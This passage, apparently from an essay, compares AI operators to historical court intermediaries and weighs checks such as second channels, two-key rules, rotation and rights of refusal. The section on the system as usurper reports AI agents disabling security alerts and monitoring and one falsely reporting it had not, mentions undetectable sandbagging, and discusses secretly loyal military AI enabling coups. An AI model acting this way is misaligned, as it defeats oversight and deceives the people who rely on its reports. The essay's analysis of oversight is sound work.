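The fifth premise therefore looks weak if the system is sound and fairly strong if it is not. Operators who wanted to keep their positions would have to alter the system before the council had a reason to dismiss them.

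### How operators differ from courtiers

Some features of AI would make it harder for an intermediary to usurp power. For example, a council could run a second copy of its system under a separate team and compare the answers. An emperor could not copy his secretary to check the secretary's account of the day's memorials. The comparison would expose tampering with one copy, but not a bias that the trainers had built in before the system was copied.

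Logs could also show who made a decision. Historians of the Ming still argue about whether the emperor or a eunuch made particular decisions. A commander who can ask for a plain explanation is better off than a Qing magistrate whose clerks spoke a dialect he did not know.

Courtiers who took power needed many people to go along with them. The Tang eunuchs needed the palace army, and Charles Martel needed his warriors. Such supporters could desert, as Wei Zhongxian's allies did when a new emperor turned against him. If a superintelligence supplied both labour and armed force, as *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that advanced AI could, a dozen operators might govern without any followers.

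The operators might not need a nominal ruler either. The Frankish mayors kept their Merovingian kings partly because people still obeyed orders given in the king's name. Operators would not have that reason to keep a ruler if their machines obeyed whoever held the key.

Whether the operators kept the council would depend partly on what they had altered. If the system still acted only on orders in the council's name, they would need a council. If they had changed whom it recognised as a commander, they would need one only to reassure outsiders, such as citizens, foreign governments and the owners of other AI systems. A council that still met, voted and read its two-page summaries would help hide the operators' control for as long as those outsiders could resist. Once they no longer could, the council's members would be less safe than Japan's emperors, whom successive rulers found useful.

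### Two-year commanders and twenty-year operators

A council member who serves for two years, like a term-limited legislator, may spend most of her term learning the job. She will be especially weak if the operators teach her, because they will explain the standing instructions and decide which old records are worth her time.

Long projects make this worse. If the flood works take three years, every council member who voted for them will have left before the final report arrives. The operators will remember whether the hamlet of thirty houses was meant to count as a town, but nobody on the council will. The operators could also delay an order they disliked until its supporters had left, as one Missouri legislator accused state agencies of doing.

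An honest briefing from the system could remove much of this disadvantage. The system could go through the past six years of votes with a newcomer, explain the arguments on each side, show her every change to the standing instructions and answer her questions at any hour. Suppose this cuts the time she needs to learn the job from eighteen months to one month.

| Length of term | Share left for supervision if learning takes 18 months | Share left if it takes 1 month |
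|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 25% | 96% |
| 8 years | 81% | 99% |

If council members can learn to supervise in a month, an eight-year term is hardly better than a two-year one, so the council could replace its members often without losing much supervision. The one-month figure is a guess. Butcher's interviews with American legislators also suggested that knowing how to supervise doesn't make people do it.

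However, short terms are more dangerous if the operators control the briefing. A member with ten years on the council might notice that the system's account of an old vote did not match her memory. A newcomer has no memory of the vote to check the account against, and its source seems impartial. After one complete change of membership, the false version could be the only one the council knew, although retired members could contradict it if anyone thought to ask them.

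Commanders who serve for two years would therefore be much weaker than their operators if the operators could shape the system's answers to newcomers. The commanders' inexperience would matter little if they could consult an unaltered system with complete records on their own.

### The system as the usurper

So far the system has been treated as a tool that obeys whoever holds the right key. But it also carries the commander's orders out and nearly all the information back. On a rival reading of the historical cases, the system is the intermediary to worry about, and the operators are among the people it might displace. Kolt (2026) similarly applies the economics of principal-agent problems and the law of agency to AI agents themselves in *Governing AI Agents*.

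*al-Mamluk Takeover*, a humorous essay with a serious point, compares operators to the mamluks, Egypt's slave soldiers. Sultan al-Salih Ayyub bought about a thousand Turkic boys and housed them on an island in the Nile. Mamluks trained for ten to fifteen years, converted to Islam and received their freedom and land. Their land went back to the state when they died, and their sons could not join the corps. These rules were meant to keep any mamluk from founding a powerful family.

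Al-Salih died during a war with French crusaders. His widow and a eunuch hid his death and ran the state together with the mamluk commanders. After the mamluks killed his heir, Turanshah, they made a child of the old dynasty nominal sultan for a time. Later they took over the buying and training of new mamluks, so nobody outside the corps decided who joined it or what its recruits learned to value. The essay's lesson for AI is that a servant who is loyal at first may not stay loyal.

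*Precedents for the Unprecedented* adds the Praetorian Guard and the janissaries, whom the Ottomans took as boys from Christian families and raised in barracks. It argues that cutting the janissaries off from every other loyalty made them loyal to their own corps instead. The essay deliberately collects disasters, so it can't show how often armed servants stayed loyal.

The mamluks also had ordinary human reasons to rebel, since Turanshah threatened their positions. An AI system would have comparable aims only if its training had produced them, deliberately or by accident. The two cases are more alike in who controls training, because an AI system that trains its successors could pass on its aims as the mamluks did.

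Economists disagree with some AI researchers about whether more capable agents are more dangerous. Paul Christiano feared that humans would gradually lose control to AI systems that seek influence. Hanson replied that the large literature on agency had not found smarter agents to be more troublesome, all else equal. Its models usually assume perfectly rational agents, and the losses in them are modest. He doubted that a twelve-year-old king would on average be worse off with a more capable adviser.

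Stuart Armstrong, in *And the AI would have got away with it too if*, answered with historical child kings. Edward V of England lost his throne to his protector, who became Richard III. A ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, lasted 36 days before his chief administrator deposed him. Armstrong argued that economists study agents whom strong institutions punish for going too far, and that such institutions might fail to restrain a powerful AI. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI* restates this as a doubt about whether anyone could enforce contracts with advanced AI.

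Some of Armstrong's readers objected that he had chosen his examples selectively. To show that the gap in ability matters, he would need evidence that advisers depose child rulers more often than adult ones. Chen and Lin's figures for China give him some support, since rulers who came to the throne under a regency of ministers had a higher risk of unnatural death. But those rulers were politically weak as well as young. Armstrong's point about institutions seems stronger, because an adviser's intelligence would matter much less if somebody could reliably punish him.

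Two incidents at OpenAI show how a system might weaken human control without planning to take power. In one, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), an agent working on a repair on 3 October 2026 switched off automatic alerts to the company's security team. Someone had earlier told it not to send messages while it searched the history of Slack, a workplace chat service, and it treated that instruction as a reason to suppress the alerts.

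OpenAI discovered the other case on 6 October. An agent that was moving a program to a new setup removed the program's connection to the monitoring system to match a reference version. It then falsely told the user it had not. In both cases the agent had considered whether to keep the safeguards, but took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning that the agents were too intent on finishing their tasks, but that it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation".

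Over-persistence explains these agents' behavior more naturally than ambition does, and neither agent usurped anything. But one stopped warnings from reaching the people responsible for security, and the other gave its user a false report, much as a gatekeeper at court would have done, whatever his motives.

The incidents also make it less clear what obedience means. Suppose the council told its system not to send messages during the summer recess, and the system cancelled the flood warnings. The system would have followed the council's words but defeated the council's purpose. The argument about operators depends on a stronger kind of obedience, in which the system neither stretches its instructions nor gives false reports about what it has done. Today's developers can't fully test for this. The newsletter Transformer quotes OpenAI as admitting that if its GPT-6 Astra model secretly underperformed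 on purpose, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

If the system might disobey, the operators could be deceived too. They might believe they were ruling in the council's name while the system decided what they saw, which would leave two layers of nominal rulers, as in Japan under the Hōjō. The council should use an obedient system to catch dishonest operators, but if it couldn't assume obedience, it would need honest operators to check the system. If the system and an operator each accused the other of tampering, the council might not know which to believe.

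## Keeping operators subordinate, and the value of an intermediary who can refuse

A ruler who cannot tell which of his servants is lying can look for another source of information. China's Qing emperors, who ruled from 1644 to 1912, created one that lasted more than two centuries. At first they relied on routine memorials, which other people handled before the emperor saw them, much as under the Ming.

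### Letters in locked boxes

By the 1670s some officials were also writing directly to the Kangxi emperor. Elliott's *Manchu-Language Archives* describes how these *palace memorials* worked. The official had to write his report without help, and he locked it in a box or sealed it in an envelope. A private courier, usually one of his own bondservants, carried it to an office at the edge of the inner palace. The emperor wrote his comments on it in red and returned it to the sender. According to Google Arts & Culture, the palace supplied the box and the key.

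In an early report of this kind, from January 1674, the director of the palace storehouses listed goods that people, mostly eunuchs, had taken in a single month by citing an imperial order. The goods included eighty ermine pelts and a copper basin. Kangxi replied only that he had noted the report, so the orders were presumably his, but the report would have let him discover any order that a eunuch had invented.

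This private channel soon needed staff. Kangxi's successor, Yongzheng, wrote some replies several pages long and often sent them without keeping a copy in the capital, so his officials had to find their own ways to track his decisions. The Grand Council developed in the 1720s to handle confidential business, especially military affairs, and by the 1730s it was the most important decision-making body in the government. According to the National Palace Museum's *Copies of Palace Memorials*, every memorial the emperor annotated went to the council for copying. Councillors and their clerks were soon reading and summarising memorials and proposing replies, much as the Ming grand secretaries had done.

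About 800,000 copies survived, according to statistics from 1930. They date from 1730 to 1911, an average of roughly twelve a day. One person could read twelve reports a day, but would struggle to check them all against earlier ones and write a considered answer to each. Elliott notes that palace memorials became much less private under the Qianlong emperor, who followed Yongzheng. By the nineteenth century they had almost replaced routine memorials, which the government abolished in 1901. Because the emperor's private channel had become his main one, he would have needed another private channel to check on the Grand Council.

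Heshen, a grand councillor and Qianlong's favourite, may have exploited this. When Qianlong died in 1799, his son, the Jiaqing emperor, punished Heshen and confiscated his property. The charges listed in 5000yan's *Grand Corruptor Heshen* include suppressing military reports during a rebellion. Jiaqing had good reason to discredit a man so powerful in his father's last years, but a leading councillor was well placed to hold back a report. Heshen, like Wei Zhongxian under the Ming, still depended on his protector. An industrious emperor could also do more with the council's help than alone.

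If the nine-member council that commands a superintelligence invited everybody to write to it about everything, it too would get more letters than its members could read, and it would need clerks to sort them. If it accepted only complaints about the operators, the members might be able to read every letter themselves. Keeping the complaints secret would protect the people who made them, but it would also prevent an honest operator from answering a false accusation.

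### Two keys and one president

A second channel brings in missing information, but forged orders need a different remedy. The best-known example is the handling of American nuclear weapons. Coded locks keep many of the weapons from working until a crew receives the right code. Under a two-person rule, no one may be alone with a weapon. In the control centres for land-based missiles, two officers must turn their keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both.

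Suppose one key-holder in fifty would submit a false order if he could. If two must act together and neither can influence the other, the chance that both would do it is one in 2,500. If a dishonest key-holder can talk an honest partner into it one time in ten, the chance rises to about one in 230. Two operators who have worked together for years may be closer to the second figure.

Although the rule protects a president against his subordinates, it does not protect anyone against him. Mark Milley, who as chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff was the president's main military adviser, explained the procedure to senators in *General Milley's 8 January phone call with Speaker Pelosi* (2021). Only the president can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. A *decision conference*, which includes the secretary of defense, the chairman and legal counsel, has to authenticate the order, make sure that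 the president is fully informed, and discuss whether the attack would be legal and proportionate. The memorandum does not mention a veto for any of them.

Milley had told Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, that there was "no chance" of an illegal launch. That seems too strong, because if a president ignored the lawyers' advice, only someone who refused to pass on or carry out the order could stop him. The detailed procedures are also classified, so outsiders cannot check Milley's assurance.

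The council could require keys from two operators and three of its own members for every important order, so that the operators could not forge one by themselves. The operators could still draft a misleading order and persuade three busy members to approve it.

### Divided duties, rotated staff and readable records

Milley's post also illustrates divided duties. By law the chairman is outside the chain of command, so he cannot order an attack. But presidential directives put him in what he calls the "chain of communication". He runs the system that connects the president with the forces, and orders to senior commanders normally pass through him. This division prevents him from issuing his own orders, but he could still delay or distort the president's unless the president and the commanders can also speak to each other directly.

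Dividing duties makes more work for the ruler, as the Hongwu emperor discovered when he had to coordinate 23 agencies himself. Rotating staff causes a different problem. Venice tried it with its secretaries but went back to long service. President Ashraf Ghani of Afghanistan kept replacing his military commanders, which made it harder for any of them to build a following. In September 2021, the month after the Afghan army collapsed, the American defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, told the Senate Armed Services Committee (2021) that these "frequent and unexplained rotations" had done damage. Austin was explaining a defeat his own department shared, and he also blamed corruption, poor leadership and the American agreement with the Taliban, so it is hard to say how much the rotations mattered.

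Records can expose tampering long after it happens, but the people who keep them may be the ones under suspicion. The Grand Council's clerks kept a running register of all the documents they handled. Harvard's *Entry in the Grand Council Record Book (Suishou dengji 隨手登記), DG 21.12.23* calls this register the ultimate finding aid for the council's papers. An emperor who suspected the clerks would have had to start his investigation with a register they had written.

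Elliott's account of an older set of registers suggests two more problems. The early volumes seem to have contained complete copies of memorials, but by Qianlong's reign many entries were only brief summaries. The registers were also in two languages, and in six volumes from 1653 Elliott found on average 17 per cent more memorials in Manchu than in Chinese. An official who read only Chinese would have missed some of the business, much of it military.

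A council could avoid these problems by storing complete records where the operators cannot edit them and having an unaltered system translate them.

### Who checks the checkers?

All these remedies add people, such as couriers, extra key-holders and auditors, and each is a new intermediary who may need watching. The economist Leonid Hurwicz's Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), takes up this old objection. The Roman poet Juvenal suggested that a husband gains nothing by putting his wife under guard, because he cannot trust the guards. Guards set over those guards would need guarding too, and so on without end.

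Hurwicz replied that the chain can form a circle, so three guards are enough. Guard 1 watches a treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches guard 3. He said the circle works if watching a guard makes him behave truthfully.

That is a large assumption, because a guard can see a theft and keep quiet. Suppose the treasure is worth 90, and a guard who exposes a theft earns a reward of 20. If all three guards steal the treasure and share it equally, each gets 30, which is more than the reward. A reward of 35 would break up the plot, because however they divided the treasure, at least one guard would gain more by reporting the others. The council could outbid a builder who bribes operators to win a contract, but it could hardly offer them a reward worth more than control of a superintelligence.

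Besides rewards, Hurwicz relied on *intervenors*, people whose ethical standards rule out corruption and who have enough power or respect to restrain others. He thought such people exist but are rare. A group may need only one. If one person in five is an intervenor and the council chooses its guards at random, it has a 49 per cent chance of getting at least one among three guards and an 89 per cent chance among ten. The intervenor also needs someone to tell, and may have trouble reaching them if the other guards control the messages.

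Ordinary ambition can help too. In one of Hurwicz's examples, members of an agency took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, who passed a share up to theirs. Higher judicial officials, many of whom wanted better posts, set up a sting that led to prosecutions. Voters can also end the chain by voting out supervisors who tolerate corruption. This requires free elections, which Hurwicz assumed, and voters who know that something is wrong. They would notice a flooded town, but probably not a slight bias in how someone had trained the system.

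So supervision may still work despite the regress, but it matters where the checkers come from. Twelve operators in one office who check one another are a poor version of Hurwicz's circle. The circle would work better with inspectors who have a different employer and could advance their careers by catching an operator.

### Officials who might say no

Operators can also protect other people from the council. Suppose the council orders its system to arrest all candidates for council seats. A scrupulous key-holder could refuse to submit the order, and a drafter could tell the press.

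Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, told Filan in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* that leaders who want to seize more power now need justifications that their human helpers will accept. Even soldiers who have taken power need some cooperation. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that gave up power because so many parts of society were dissatisfied with it. AI systems loyal only to one leader would remove that restraint.

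Americans still argue about two episodes in which senior officials may have prepared to resist a president. James Schlesinger was secretary of defense when Richard Nixon resigned over Watergate in August 1974. About two weeks later, newspapers reported that Schlesinger had told the military chiefs to inform him of any White House orders and not to act without his approval. Schlesinger himself was the source, according to *Two Presidents, Three Secretaries of Defense*, part of the Pentagon's official history. Years later he said his instruction covered any White House order that came in "other than through me".

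What he told the military at the time is less certain. History News Network's *The Fast One James Schlesinger Pulled on the Media* argues that the story comes from Schlesinger alone, and that no document or other official supports it. On 8 August, the day before Nixon left office, General George Brown, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs, did advise commanders to be more vigilant, but his message does not mention a coup.

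Taylor wrote in a magazine article that Brown later confirmed Schlesinger's account. But Taylor quotes Brown as saying only that the normal process would have kept a president from sending troops an order without the Pentagon's knowledge. If so, Schlesinger's instruction may have added little to the existing rules. There is no evidence that Nixon planned to use the army to stay in office, and nobody is known to have received an order they had to refuse.

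Nixon's successor, Gerald Ford, called Schlesinger's conduct "inexcusable" because it implied that military commanders might take part in something illegal. But a readiness to question orders could also have protected Nixon. An exhausted president's chief of staff is well placed to issue orders in the president's name, as the Han eunuchs did for child emperors. General Brown's legal aide doubted that commanders would have obeyed extraordinary orders from Alexander Haig, the White House chief of staff.

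On 8 January 2021, two days after supporters of President Donald Trump stormed the Capitol, Pelosi telephoned Milley to ask about Trump's ability to launch nuclear weapons. By Milley's account, he told her that he was not qualified to judge the president's mental health. He then met senior officers to go over the launch procedures and informed the acting secretary of defense of her call. Earlier that day he had telephoned a Chinese general, Li Zuocheng, to reassure him that the United States was not about to attack. Milley testified that eleven people joined him on the call with Li and that he had coordinated it with the acting secretary's staff.

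*Peril*, a book by the journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa, makes this sound more like resistance. In the book, Milley says he would be "involved" in any decision to launch nuclear weapons, according to Talking Points Memo's *The Biggest Takeaways From Milley’s Fiery Senate Testimony*. The book also claims that he promised to warn China if Trump ordered an attack, according to DW's *US General defends calls with Chinese military* (2021). A passage quoted by Coffee or Die describes Milley's task as "pulling a Schlesinger".

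Milley denied trying to "usurp authority" or put himself in the chain of command. The Washington Times (2021) reported that some Republicans called for him to resign and accused him of circumventing the military's civilian leaders. But *Did Gen. Mark Milley overstep on nuclear launch meeting, call to China?* (Greenberg and Jacobson, 2021) notes that Defense Department guidelines do include the chairman in the discussion before a nuclear attack. Accounts of the meeting leave some doubt about whether he only reminded officers of this, which would have changed nothing, or told them to wait for his consent, which would have given him a veto that the law does not.

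Critics of both men have a good argument even if neither had bad motives. Under the American constitution, Congress can impeach and remove a dangerous president, or the vice-president and a majority of the cabinet can declare him unable to serve. An official who privately decides to hold up a president's orders bypasses those procedures, and the next official might do the same to a sane president whose policies he dislikes. The objection is stronger against a general than against Schlesinger, a civilian the president had appointed to run the department.

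On the other hand, impeachment takes weeks at best and a missile can cross the world in about half an hour, so somebody has to be able to question a catastrophic order in the meantime.

### Refusing without commanding

The council's operators may take over, but if it removed them, nobody could refuse its orders. An operator who took over would be just as hard to refuse, especially if he had got rid of the other eleven.

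The council can reduce the conflict between these dangers, because it takes less power to block an order than to write one. Ming officials in the Offices of Scrutiny could send back an improper edict but could not issue a better one. Suppose that each of the council's twelve operators sees the final text of an important order and may refuse it but not change it, and that each refuses one in a hundred proper orders and six in ten bad ones.

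| Refusals needed to block an order | Proper orders blocked | Bad orders blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | More than 99.9% |
| 3 | 0.02% | 99.7% |
| 7 | Almost none | 67% |

With these invented figures, three refusals are a good threshold for blocking an order. If one were enough, a single nervous operator could stop the government's work, and if seven were needed, a third of the bad orders would get through.

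The calculation assumes that the operators decide independently. If the council frightened them, they might all stay silent. If they conspired, they could block everything until the council raised their pay or let them choose its next members. The council could limit such extortion by letting a court overrule a refusal within a few days. It could also give the right of refusal to judges or randomly chosen citizens who have no other control over the system, but they would rely on somebody else to explain what a 400-page plan would do.

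### A machine that follows the law

Another proposal is to build the machine to refuse unlawful orders from its commanders. It would then refuse to arrest the council's electoral rivals even if no human operator was left to object. This rule would have to be adopted deliberately. Davidson says that current American law might allow robot soldiers that simply follow the president's instructions.

The proposal depends on who interprets the law. Suppose the council's charter limits members to two years "except in an emergency", and after a flood the council declares an emergency and cancels the election. If the system accepts the council's reading of the charter, the term limit doesn't restrain the council. If the operators write the system's legal guidance, they gain a say over who commands it. If the system interprets the charter itself, it might do so more consistently than any judge, but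 the commanders would have to accept an interpretation that its trainers might have influenced.

Courts are the most obvious alternative, since they already settle such disputes and do not normally command anyone. But they are slow, and the system would need a reliable way to learn their decisions. An ambitious council could also fill them with its supporters. Davidson describes leaders who packed the courts while changing the law to concentrate power in their own hands, and considers Venezuela the best example. A system that followed the law there would have obeyed an aspiring autocrat more readily with each legal change.

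While the judges deliberate, the system could carry on with ordinary work, such as running the pumps, and suspend orders that involve force or change who may command it. But inaction is not always safe. Davidson argues that a plotter could succeed if only 10 per cent of a country's military AI systems were secretly loyal to him and the other 90 per cent did nothing in a constitutional crisis. To stop him, those other systems would have to act on somebody's view of which government was lawful.

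Even an undisputed law can cause harm if a machine enforces it completely. Hurwicz mentions Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol, as a rule that the authorities never enforced effectively. A superintelligence that controlled the police might have done so. People who write laws usually expect officials to use some discretion, and a few laws are much worse than Prohibition.

Courts still seem the best available interpreters, at least while their judges are independent of both the commanders and the operators. A council with a law-abiding system would also have reason to keep some people who can refuse, because they could object to a lawful order that the system would carry out.
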